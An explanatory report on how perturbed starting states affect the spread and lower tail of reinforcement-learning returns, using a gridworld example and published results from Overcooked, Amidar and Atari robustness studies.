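# Perturbed starting states and the tail of the return distribution in reinforcement learning

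## What is a return distribution, and where does its spread come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers use it to train game players, walking robots and drones. They usually summarize a trained program's performance by its average score over a set of test runs. But the program rarely gets exactly that score, and two programs with the same average can have very different worst runs. The return distribution describes how often a single trained program obtains each possible score.

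### A gridworld with one start

A gridworld, a toy problem on a board of squares, illustrates the basic terms. In this example, the board is five squares wide and three high. The *agent* (the thing that moves) starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and a pit lies halfway between them. The *state* is the square the agent occupies. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. After each action, the environment gives the agent a *reward*, a number that is 10 for stepping onto the goal, −10 for stepping into the pit and −1 for any other move. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point, which here is the goal, the pit or a limit of 20 moves.

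A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current research it is usually a neural network, but this board needs only thirteen arrows, one for every square except the pit and the goal. Suppose every training episode began in the bottom left corner, and training produced the arrows below. The number beside each arrow is the total reward of an episode that begins in that square.

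| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ↓ 5 | ↓ 6 | ↓ 7 | ↓ 8 | ↑ −20 |
| Middle row | → 6 | → 7 | → 8 | → 9 | ↓ 10 |
| Bottom row | ↑ 5 (usual start) | → −10 | pit | → 10 | goal |

From the usual start the agent goes up, along the middle row and down to the goal. Five moves cost 1 each and the sixth earns 10, which makes 5. That total is the *return*. For an episode of n moves with rewards r₁ to rₙ,

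G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Many training algorithms use a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The undiscounted sum is the natural quantity for judging a finished policy. For example, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, train with discounted targets but evaluate with the undiscounted sum over each episode. In this report, "return" alone means the undiscounted sum.

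No policy can earn more than 5 from the usual start, but two of the arrows are bad. An agent that begins one square to the right of the corner walks straight into the pit, and an agent that begins in the top right corner pushes against the wall until time runs out.

### One return per start

The arrows on this board are fixed and a move always has the same result, so each starting square has exactly one return. A thousand runs from the usual start would all return 5. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes this as the case in which every run of a policy leads to the same return value. In this case, returns can vary only if the starting square varies.

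The *initial-state distribution*, written ρ₀, gives the probability ρ₀(s) that an episode begins in state s. With the usual start, every episode begins in the same square, so ρ₀ is 1 for that square and 0 for the others. If the agent is instead equally likely to begin in any of the thirteen squares, and the arrows and board stay the same, the return becomes random. Its distribution is the thirteen numbers in the table, each with probability 1/13.

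In a histogram of these returns, the height of each bar is the number of squares that produce that return. The bars at −20, for the agent stuck at the wall, and −10, for the pit, each have a height of one. There are no bars between −10 and 5. The remaining squares produce returns from 5 to 10, with two squares each at 5, 6, 7 and 8, one at 9 and two at 10. The average return is 51/13, or about 3.9, which lies in the gap between −10 and 5, so no square produces it.

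A *quantile* is a point in such a histogram identified by the share of outcomes below it. Because several episodes can tie, the 10% quantile is usually defined as the smallest return for which at least 10% of episodes are at or below it. One start in thirteen (7.7%) returns −20, and adding the one that returns −10 brings the share to 15.4%, so the 10% quantile is −10. The 50% quantile, or median, is 7. The 25% and 75% quantiles are 5 and 8, and the interval between them, whose width is the interquartile range, contains neither disaster.

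The *tail* is the end of the histogram. For returns, the bad tail is the low end, and *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines risk as how heavy that end is and how far it extends. The cutoff for the tail is arbitrary, but a common choice is the worst 10% of episodes, whose average is called conditional value at risk. If the measured quantity is a cost, the bad tail is the high end. Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a safety budget of 25 per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, so it meets the budget on average even though one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

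### Chance in the environment and in the policy

Most tasks have some randomness that the board with fixed arrows lacks. Suppose the floor of the square above the pit is slippery, so that one time in ten the agent slides down into the pit, whatever action the policy picked. From the usual start, the return is now 5 with probability 0.9 and −13 with probability 0.1, when the agent makes three ordinary moves and then falls. The expected return drops to 3.2, although every episode begins in the same square.

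The spread can also come from the policy, even on a dry floor. In many policies, the network outputs probabilities and the program draws an action from them. If the policy picks "down" above the pit one time in ten, the return distribution from the usual start is identical to the one on the slippery floor. A tester therefore can't tell from a histogram of returns alone where the spread came from. They have to know what was random in the test, or hold one thing fixed at a time.

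The expected return averages over all of this at once. For a policy π,

J(π) = Σₛ ρ₀(s) · E[G | start s, policy π]

where the sum runs over the possible starts and E averages over the randomness of the environment and the policy's own random choices. The spread splits along the same line. Write m(s) for the mean return from start s and v(s) for the variance of the return around that mean. Then

variance of G = variance of m(s) across starts + average of v(s) across starts

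On the dry board with fixed arrows every v(s) is zero and only the difference between starts remains. With a single start the difference between starts vanishes, and whatever spread remains comes from chance during the episode. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, a work from *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018)

When transitions and rewards are deterministic, the spread of the return from a given state and action comes entirely from the random policy.

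All of this spread comes from randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the random return to describe this intrinsic randomness, as opposed to uncertainty about the environment. Someone who knew every rule of the slippery board would still see returns of 5 and −13.

Flageat and colleagues list other sources of noise: the sensors, the motors, the reward signal and the policy's parameters. To measure the resulting spread, they trained policies for two simulated robots, ran each finished policy 256 times, and computed the median distance of its returns from their median. With soft actor-critic, a common training algorithm, and no noise beyond random starts and the simulator's own dynamics, that distance was 1.7 for the four-legged Ant, on an average return of about 7,270. Adding motor noise raised it to 119.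 For the running robot HalfCheetah, the distance was already 151 without the extra noise, on an average return of about 5,660, and motor noise raised it only to 210. The same kind of randomness can therefore be negligible in one task and dominant in another. These figures don't fully isolate each source's contribution, because each policy also trained under the noise it faced in testing. They also describe typical episodes, since half the returns lie farther from the median than this distance, possibly much farther.

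Nobody can hold everything fixed on a physical machine. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested robot-arm policies that had learned from human demonstrations instead of reward. Every test used the same ten placements of felt balls, yet two tests of the same trained policy differed by an average of 2 successes in 10. Small placement errors, changes in the light and random sampling inside some of the policies could all have contributed.

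### One policy or many training runs

Training also involves chance, which creates another kind of spread that is easy to confuse with the spread of a policy's returns. A *random seed*, the number that initialises a program's random-number generator, determines such things as the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions early in training. The same algorithm produces a different policy when the seed changes.

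In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover in a simulator that repeats exactly, and evaluated every policy on the same 20 episodes. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical networks, each with an average return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27 across runs. That standard deviation measures only the differences between policies, not how much any one policy's return varies between episodes.

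The spread between runs has long misled researchers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten HalfCheetah training runs that differed only in their seeds into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average learning curves. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a case in which the mean return across trained agents was about −425, while most agents earned about −450 and a few about −250.

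Chan and colleagues accordingly measure variability across training runs separately from variability across repeated runs of a fixed policy. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) found that the two can be confused in Atari video games. They trained ten models per game and algorithm, each with its own seed, and played 100 games with every model. In one set of ten, the models had similar score histograms, but each histogram was wide, so a researcher who sampled only a few games per model could have mistaken that width for a difference between seeds. On Q\*bert, individual models trained with one of the algorithms had score histograms with two peaks, and the mean score of about 2,425 was among the scores they obtained least often.

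From here on, a return distribution means the distribution of returns from one trained policy with fixed parameters. Collecting it requires running more episodes without further training.

### What a good return from the usual start covers

When an agent trains in a *fixed layout*, the map, objects and rules are the same in every episode. The start may still vary, though in the gridworld it did not. Changing the layout during testing adds another source of spread. Tetteh and Fleming drew a new layout at every reset in their navigation tests, so their cost distributions combine the effects of different maps and different starts.

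When the layout and start are both fixed, a deterministic policy on a deterministic board always follows the same path. In the gridworld, the path from the usual corner start covers six of the thirteen squares and misses the two with bad arrows. Replacing those arrows with good ones therefore leaves the return from that start at 5, and no number of episodes from there would distinguish the two policies. But the average return over all thirteen starts rises from 3.9 to 7.4.

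*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) points out that an agent tries many actions early in training, then settles into a policy and experiences the same transitions again and again. The network can then come to rely on regularities that hold only along the usual path. Learned estimates of future reward can show a related effect. In an inventory-control problem in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026), exploration reached only one corner of the state space, and the estimates were accurate there but unreliable elsewhere.

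The unvisited states can be ordinary ones that other agents reach. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) starts an agent from the middle of successful episodes by other, independently trained agents in the same fixed environment. The states that six agents visited hardly overlapped, and one agent examined in detail had a low failure rate only when started from its own states. The agents that first reached the other states had gone on to earn high returns, so good outcomes were possible from them.

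Nowak (2026), in *StructRL*, tests such states directly in DoorKey, a small gridworld in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides success from the usual start, he measures the share of all reachable states from which a policy reaches the goal, which amounts to an average over a new initial-state distribution. Policies from a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, succeeded from the usual start in only one training run out of ten, yet reached the goal from 38% of reachable states. This may be partly because many of those states lie beyond the hard part, with the key in hand or the door already open. The wider test also mixed in random actions, which can free a stuck agent. Success from the usual start can therefore be higher or lower than success from other states, depending on which states the new distribution weights most heavily.

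## How are starting states perturbed for a test?

A test episode can start in a state the agent passes through in nearly every episode, in one it could reach but normally doesn't, or in one it couldn't reach from its usual start by any sequence of actions. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) formalize this division of states in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

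### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

*On-policy* states are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than a small number α when it follows its own policy from the usual start. A state is reachable if at least one policy would encounter it with probability greater than α from that start. *Off-policy* states are the reachable states that are not on-policy. *Unreachable* states are all the others for which the rules still define what happens next. A screen of random pixels doesn't count as an unreachable state of a video game because it isn't a state of the game.

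On the thirteen-square board, six squares are on-policy and seven are off-policy. None is unreachable, because the agent can move in four directions and get to every square. Witty and colleagues illustrate unreachable states with a gridworld in which every move goes right, either straight or diagonally. The agent can never get from its fixed start to the upper left corner, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal.

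Witty and colleagues count an agent as good on a class of states if, in every state of the class, its estimate of future reward is within δ of what it actually earns, and what it earns is within β of the best possible. For off-policy and unreachable states, both conditions must hold whatever action the agent takes first. An agent that stores a separate entry for every state could pass on all the reachable states by visiting each of them in training. It would have learned nothing about the unreachable ones, so Witty and colleagues regard those as the real test of generalization.

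*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly looser definition, in which a state is reachable if the probability of getting to it is above zero. In the paper's example, a start with the agent moved to another square is reachable, but a start with a new background colour is not, because no action changes the background.

### Ways of making a new start

The simplest method is to let the agent idle for a random number of steps before the policy takes over. In tests on Atari games, researchers often do this with "no-op" actions, which press no buttons. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that this defeats an agent that replays one memorized sequence of actions, but that the effect varies by game, with none in Freeway.

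Random actions usually take the agent further. Witty and colleagues let the tested agent play normally for 100 to 900 steps, made it take 10 or 20 random actions, then gave control back to the policy. The tester has to check that the random actions don't end the episode early and that they lead to a state the policy wouldn't have reached anyway.

States from human play are more varied, partly because people don't always play for points. Witty and colleagues had four people each play 30 games of their version of Amidar, in which the player traces the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They then took starting states from nine time points in 75 of the recorded games. However, researchers choose whose play to record and which moments to use, and those choices can bias the test.

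Another trained agent can supply starts without any human players. For the relay test, *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* recorded 200 episodes from each source agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns and sampled five states from each. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot-arm policies, took most of its starts from failed episodes. Three annotators marked the point where an episode went wrong and never recovered, for example after the arm dropped an object. To recreate that point, the tester resets the simulator and replays the recorded actions, so every policy takes over from the same point. Li and colleagues accepted a replay only if the gripper and objects ended up within 2 millimetres of their recorded positions.

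In a physics simulator, the tester can also change the numbers that describe the start. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) used simulated robots whose starting state is drawn at random from a set range in each dimension. They multiplied the drawn state by factors of up to 100. If a joint normally starts within 0.01 radians of zero, a factor of 100 lets it start up to 1 radian away, or about 57 degrees.

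The most precise method is to edit the hidden variables from which the simulator draws the picture. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simply places the agent at ten random positions in each room that an earlier policy had visited. Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar so that they could edit much more. They removed between one and four enemies, shifted one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path, marked up to four line segments as already traced, or moved the player to a random tile with at least one tile between it and any enemy. They also added a new line segment, which arguably changes the map slightly. Because each edit alters one thing, a failure can be traced to its cause. This is harder with a state from human play, which differs from the usual start in many ways at once.

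### Sensor noise, changed dynamics and new maps

All these methods change the true state once, before the policy takes over, and then let the environment follow its usual dynamics. Sensor noise instead changes only what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models this with an adversary that replaces the agent's observation of the state s with a false state, ν(s). The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

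Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Thrower, a simulated arm that throws a ball at a target. For policies trained on 100 different random starts, multiplying the starting state by 100 lowered the average score from −49.7 to −58.9. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.2 to every observation lowered it from −49.8 to −93.7. The figures show that a good result on one test is a poor predictor of the result on the other. Because the two disturbances have no common scale, we can't conclude that noise is worse in general.

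Changed dynamics alter what happens after an action. For example, *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) varies gravity and the masses of the cart and pole in a balancing task. Another example is "sticky" actions, where the game has a fixed chance at every step, such as 25%, of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends them for Atari because a deterministic game with a perturbed start is still deterministic once the episode is under way, so an algorithm that memorizes action sequences can still do well.

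A new map changes the layout. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adds a large wall segment to a maze. Unlike a perturbed start in a fixed layout, this makes some of what the policy has learned about where the walls are false. A new map could still be described formally as a new starting state. Weltevrede and colleagues treat whatever stays fixed for a whole episode as part of the state, and a wall could be included in the same way.

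### How far is the new start from the old one?

"Slightly different" needs a measure. Work on sensor noise mostly uses numerical distance. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, allows any false observation in which no coordinate differs from the true one by more than ε. Written out, the distance between states x and y is

d(x, y) = largest value of |xᵢ − yᵢ| over all coordinates i

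This works badly for objects. Suppose a grid of zeros and ones records where each object in a kitchen is. Moving one onion changes a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0, so the distance is 1. Rearranging the whole kitchen also gives a distance of 1, and any ε below 1 rules out moving even one onion.

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) count meaningful edits instead. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. Its counters are empty at the usual start, so there is nothing to move. An edit puts an onion or a dish on a counter, or puts onions in an empty pot. The distance between two starts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, and Wang and Liu allowed at most three. A limit such as "at most three objects moved" works the same way. The count depends on what the tester treats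 as one edit. For Wang and Liu, filling a pot is a single edit however many onions go in.

They also require that the new start be reachable from the standard one under the original rules. Somebody could have left that onion on the counter, so the test covers a situation that might arise in a real kitchen. Witty and colleagues wanted the opposite, a state the agent couldn't have met in training, such as an Amidar game that begins with a segment already traced. Both requirements are reasonable, but failure from a reachable start exposes a gap that more exploration could have filled, while failure from an unreachable one shows that the policy generalizes poorly from what it learned.

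Neither requirement ensures that the start is fair. A walking robot can easily reach a state in which it is already falling and cannot recover, whereas the unreachable corner in the gridworld is harmless.

### Was the start simply harder?

A low return from a new start may be the policy's fault, or it may be the best anyone could do. Write m(s), as before, for the policy's mean return from start s, and m\*(s) for the highest mean return that any policy could achieve from there. The difference is called *regret*:

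regret(s) = m\*(s) − m(s)

On the thirteen-square board, the policy earns 5 from the top left corner and 10 from the square beside the goal, but its regret is zero from both, because the returns differ only due to the length of the walk. From the two squares with bad arrows it earns −10 and −20, where the best policy would earn 6 and 9, so the regrets are 16 and 29. If the board had a fourteenth square with walls on all sides, every policy would earn −20 from it, the same return the agent gets when stuck in the top right corner, but the regret would be zero.

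Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used regret to generate training mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A generator rewarded for low returns tended to produce mazes with unreachable goals, but a generator rewarded for regret gets no reward for such mazes.

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) defines a "bug" as any state where the policy's value falls short of the best possible value. A perturbed start reveals a new weakness only if this gap, the regret, is wider there than at the original start. Confirming this exactly requires solving the task optimally, which is usually infeasible for the tasks people train policies on. But one better policy is enough to prove that a state is a bug. If another policy earns 4 from a start where the tested one earns −10, the regret is at least 14. An optimistic estimate of the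 best return doesn't prove a bug by itself, because there may be no policy that can achieve it.

Practical benchmarks are therefore mostly other policies:

- **The agent that supplied the start.** In the relay test, source agents failed from fewer than 4% of their own states on average, whichever robot and training algorithm the researchers used. The states were clearly manageable.
- **A panel of policies.** Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a start only if at least one policy on the panel passes, and measure its difficulty by the share that fail. Li and colleagues ran four policies five times each and kept starts with between 2 and 18 successes in the 20 attempts.
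- **An agent trained from the new start.** Witty and colleagues trained one for each type of edit. Four of the five earned between 74% and 94% of what the original agent earned from its usual start. The fifth, trained with some enemies removed, earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should hardly make the game harder, so this benchmark probably reflects bad training more than a difficult start.
- **A challenger trained on the tested policy's own records.** He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, run both agents from the same start and report a fault whenever the challenger earns more. They take a challenger's failure to win as a sign that the policy is near-optimal, which goes too far: an agent that learned from those records may share the policy's blind spots.

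Some tests don't need a second policy. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, searches for starts that a policy solves even though it fails an easier version. In a pole-balancing task, where the easier version starts with the pole closer to upright, the search found over 100 such cases. Witty and colleagues also compare the agent's own forecast of its reward with the reward it earns. An unsolvable start doesn't distort that comparison, but an agent that correctly forecasts its own avoidable failure would pass the test.

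### The choice of starts defines the tail

Even a perfectly fair set of starts doesn't determine a return distribution until each start has a weight. If ρ is the initial-state distribution of the test, then

P(G ≤ g) = Σₛ ρ(s) · P(G ≤ g | start s)

The tester chooses the first factor, and the policy and environment determine the second. The table shows four choices of the first factor for the policy on the thirteen-square board. An episode fails if the agent falls into the pit or runs out of time.

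| Where test episodes begin | Mean return | Average of worst 10% | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the usual start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Usual start 99% of the time, otherwise any of the 13 squares | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.15% |
| Any of the 13 squares, equally likely | 3.9 | −17.7 | 15% |
| Any of the 7 off-policy squares, equally likely | 0.9 | −20.0 | 29% |

The policy is the same in every row. Published tests contain such choices too, though they are less visible. Li and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, so a policy's recovery rate is an average over a curated collection and doesn't measure how often a robot would reach those situations on its own. Their filter also removes the starts from which nearly every attempt failed. Some of those may have been solvable, and they would have formed the far end of the tail. Wang and Liu helpfully report separate averages for starts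 drawn at random and starts selected to do harm, but they don't estimate how often either kind occurs in real kitchens.

Scores also depend on how many points are left to win at the starting state. A full game of Pong offers 21 points, and an agent that takes over late can't score them all, so *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* warns against comparing scores across starting states. Mixing early and late starts would lengthen the lower tail of the score distribution even for a perfect agent.

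A tail figure therefore has to be reported with the list of starting states, their weights and any filter. If one tester reports −17.7 for the worst 10% of episodes on the small board, another could honestly report anything from −20 to 10 for the same policy by choosing different starting states.

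## How much do policies trained in one layout lose from perturbed starts?

In published tests, the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole score. Policies trained from a single start tend to lose the most, and those trained from many starts tend to lose the least. The tests also differ in the task, what the policy observes and the size of the perturbation, so no single figure is typical.

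### Three edits to a kitchen

The largest losses come from Overcooked, a soup-making game. Before play began, Wang and Liu made up to three edits to the kitchen, such as putting an onion on a counter. A single policy controlled both cooks. At each of the game's 800 steps, it chose whether each cook would wait, move in one of four directions, or interact with an object.

Wang and Liu studied two training methods on six layouts of varying difficulty. In *self-play*, the policy learns only from games in which it controls both cooks. In *fictitious co-play*, it learns alongside a pool of ready-made partners. The pool in this study had four partners, each saved at three skill levels. Wang and Liu trained five policies with each method, for 10 million steps.

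Wang and Liu then ran the policies for 100 games from each of 40 randomly edited starts and 10 starts that an algorithm had chosen to hurt performance. They later retrained some policies in edited kitchens and, for a fair comparison, gave the original policies extra training in the usual kitchen.

In the Cross layout, self-play policies with this extra practice averaged 399.5 points from the usual start. Random edits cut the average to 36.1, and chosen edits cut it to 5.0. Across the six layouts, random edits removed between 74% and 96% of the average score, and chosen edits removed between 88% and 99%.

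The random edits are more worrying because they need no adversary. A person could do the same damage by absent-mindedly putting down three onions. Wang and Liu also tried random edits that excluded anything common in ordinary play, and these did more harm than unfiltered ones. Unfiltered edits can include situations the policy has practice with, such as an onion on a counter where it often puts onions.

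A start selected to harm one policy also harmed the other four, less than it harmed the first but more than a random start did. Policies from separate training runs therefore shared some weak points.

Fictitious co-play helped in the first round of tests, presumably because varied partners lead the cooks into more varied situations. The advantage was less consistent after the extra practice, which used self-play for all policies. When started from randomly edited states, the co-play policies still averaged 234.7 in Coordination Ring, against 88.4 for self-play, but only 16.8 in Matrix, against 46.9 for self-play.

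### Choosing edits with a gradient

Testing every combination of three edits would require many games from each one. Wang and Liu instead estimate the damage from games in the usual kitchen. At each step t they record the state sₜ and the policy's preferred action aₜ\*. They then calculate how quickly the probability of that action would change if the numbers describing the kitchen's contents changed. This rate of change is the gradient, ∇π(aₜ\* | sₜ). If s₀ describes the contents of the usual kitchen and ŝ₀ those of the edited one, the estimated damage is

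J(ŝ₀) = Σₜ ∇π(aₜ\* | sₜ) · (s₀ − ŝ₀)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose the policy picks "interact" with probability 0.9 at some step, and placing an onion on a particular counter would change one entry in the state description from 0 to 1. If the gradient for that entry is −0.2, the estimated probability falls to 0.7, and the step adds 0.2 to J. The onion's score is the sum over all the steps. Each edit in Overcooked affects its own part of the description, so Wang and Liu can score the edits separately. They discard those that often arise in ordinary play and combine the highest-scoring ones that remain.

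The estimate is rough. A gradient describes small changes, but adding an onion changes an entry from 0 to 1. The method also assumes that the onion stays where it is and that the game otherwise goes on as before. A drop in the probability of the preferred action might not lower the score either, since another action may be just as good. The 10 chosen starts are therefore bad, but they may not be the worst that three edits can produce.

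### Retraining on edited kitchens

The obvious remedy is to continue training from the edited starts, but a policy that scores nearly zero gets hardly any reward to learn from. Wang and Liu therefore retrain in two stages, using the usual start and ten edited ones, five random and five chosen.

In the first stage, Wang and Liu record 20 games in the usual kitchen, apply the edits to the recorded states without playing any new games, and train the policy to act in the edited states much as it did in the originals. They reason that an onion on a counter seldom gets in the way, so the original action is usually still sensible.

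But a policy that copied the old behaviour exactly would not respond to the edits, even where they matter. Wang and Liu therefore soften the target by dividing the network's raw outputs by 1.5 before converting them to probabilities. With two possible actions, this turns a 90% preference for one into about 81%. The network's estimate of future reward can also differ from the old one by up to 5% without penalty. A separate term in the training objective preserves the policy's behaviour in the unedited kitchen.

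The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning for 8 million steps, with episodes that begin from the mixture of usual and edited starts.

Wang and Liu compared this method with two others. RADIAL trains a policy to withstand small numerical errors in its observations. "Varied starts" uses reinforcement learning from the same mixture of starts, without the first stage. Each cell below gives the average scores from the usual start, random edits and chosen edits, rounded to whole points. The last column averages the six layouts.

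| Training | Coordination Ring | Cross | Double Rings | Double Counters | Matrix | Clear Division | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, extra practice | 342 / 88 / 37 | 400 / 36 / 5 | 325 / 54 / 39 | 305 / 30 / 9 | 321 / 47 / 11 | 550 / 24 / 5 | 374 / 46 / 18 |
| Co-play, extra practice | 366 / 235 / 121 | 399 / 76 / 19 | 328 / 45 / 38 | 324 / 38 / 7 | 308 / 17 / 1 | 631 / 46 / 5 | 393 / 76 / 32 |
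| RADIAL | 274 / 139 / 103 | 288 / 48 / 51 | 205 / 44 / 15 | 218 / 75 / 53 | 202 / 40 / 15 | 304 / 40 / 25 | 248 / 64 / 44 |
| Varied starts | 312 / 240 / 221 | 392 / 173 / 91 | 304 / 176 / 154 | 331 / 151 / 88 | 331 / 173 / 106 | 540 / 243 / 114 | 368 / 193 / 129 |
| Two-stage, from self-play | 373 / 270 / 197 | 460 / 279 / 196 | 373 / 190 / 138 | 353 / 181 / 99 | 336 / 209 / 108 | 612 / 365 / 248 | 418 / 249 / 164 |
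| Two-stage, from co-play | 457 / 390 / 309 | 460 / 334 / 206 | 354 / 219 / 179 | 341 / 171 / 121 | 352 / 179 / 58 | 759 / 468 / 289 | 454 / 293 / 194 |

In Cross, the best of the retrained policies averaged 334 from random edits, while the self-play policies with extra practice averaged 36. Scores about 300 points higher were therefore possible in the edited kitchens, so nearly all of the original loss came from the policies rather than from the kitchens being harder.

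More practice in the usual kitchen didn't help with edited ones. RADIAL helped a little against chosen edits, but it lowered the score in the usual kitchen by a third. The small benefit is unsurprising, since RADIAL prepares a policy for tiny numerical errors, and even one onion changes the state by far more than that.

The two-stage method has the best averages, and Wang and Liu present it as the clear winner. But plain training from varied starts already gives about three quarters of its improvement over extra self-play, for both random and chosen edits. Against chosen edits in Coordination Ring and Double Rings, plain training even beats the two-stage policies that began from self-play. Most of the benefit seems to come from the varied starts.

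Retraining on ten edited starts was enough to improve play from many others, since at least 30 of the 40 random test starts were not among those ten. However, all the edited starts came from the same three kinds of edit. The best retrained policies still score 35% less from random edits than from the usual start, and 57% less from chosen edits.

### Amidar in 2018

Seven years earlier, Witty and colleagues had found a similar weakness in an agent playing the line-tracing game Amidar. The agent learned from the pixels of the four most recent frames, using a deep Q-network with the best refinements then available. It trained from one fixed start until its reward levelled off at around 50 million actions.

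In one example, marking a single line segment as already traced cut the agent's reward to roughly a tenth, though the change should have been harmless because it left slightly less of the board to complete. Of the five kinds of edit, filling in segments and moving the player to a random tile hurt performance most. Benchmark agents that trained from such starts showed that the game was still playable after either edit.

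From these positions, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had traced a single segment.

Monitoring the agent's estimates of its future reward would not have revealed that it was about to fail. From the usual start, the estimates had small errors in both directions. From edited starts, and from reachable states that the agent normally avoids, they were always too high, and the overestimates were largest where the agent earned least.

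Witty and colleagues also compared the activity of the network's last layer in the edited states with its activity in training states. The edits that hurt performance most produced activity far from anything in training, so the network's representation of a board with one extra traced segment was not close to its representation of the original board.

They then tried three changes to training:

- **Less training.** Versions of the agent saved after 10 to 40 million actions did slightly better from edited starts than the finished agent, although they scored less from the usual one.
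- **A smaller network.** Halving the layers that combine the visual features helped more than the other reductions in size. Removing one of the layers that process the image also helped, particularly when the edits involved enemies.
- **Random opening actions.** This had the largest effect. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the ordinary agent from edited starts and from positions in human games. It also did better from the usual start.

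Random actions can only lead to reachable states, while the edits produced states unreachable from the usual start, so the extra variety also helped agents in states it had not supplied. But when Witty and colleagues kept the image-processing layers and retrained the rest for enemies that moved by a different rule, the agents with random openings had no consistent advantage. They had become better at this version of Amidar, but had not necessarily learned a more reusable representation of it.

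This evidence comes from one game and one family of algorithms, and the enemies in Witty and colleagues' simulator normally follow a fixed timetable. An agent can do well by memorizing that timetable, so the one they tested may have been more brittle than one trained against less predictable enemies.

### Atari with the pieces moved

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of Atari agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games, each made by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. They tested trained agents on 17 games without further training, running each agent for 30 episodes on each version of a game.

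Every algorithm lost much of its score overall, but most of the variations aren't perturbed starts. Some recolour objects, which changes only the observation. Others change how enemies behave, remove enemies or replace the map. The table separates these cases for DQN, PPO and IMPALA, three widely used algorithms. Scores are averages over the middle half of the episodes.

| Variation | What changes | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
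|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling: player shifted to the right | Position | 34 → 36 | 67 → 63 | 45 → 39 |
| Boxing: fighters swap places | Position | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | Position | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | Picture only | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | Task itself | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
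| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball leaves it | Task itself | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | Task itself | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: another maze | Task itself | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The first three rows come closest to perturbed starts, although the moved shields could be called a slightly different map, since they never move back. The results are mixed. Bowling scores hardly changed, but they were already low compared with the human average of about 110 in the same study, so the agents had less skill to lose. When the boxers were swapped, DQN and PPO lost nearly half their score, while IMPALA lost nothing.

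In Space Invaders, the policy that scored higher from the usual start was also the more fragile one. With the shields in their normal place, DQN scored three times as much as PPO. Moving the shields by one pixel reduced DQN's score to 1,314, while PPO scored 1,533, slightly more than usual. When the shields were moved by three pixels, a change that many people wouldn't notice, PPO scored more than twice as much as DQN.

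The lower rows contain the most striking failures, such as the Freeway agent that can't get its chicken across a road full of stationary cars. These failures are good evidence that the agents relied on different regularities from those a person would use. In Pong, for example, an agent can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually move together. But these rows can't be used to measure how much return an agent loses from a different start, because the game behaves differently for the whole episode.

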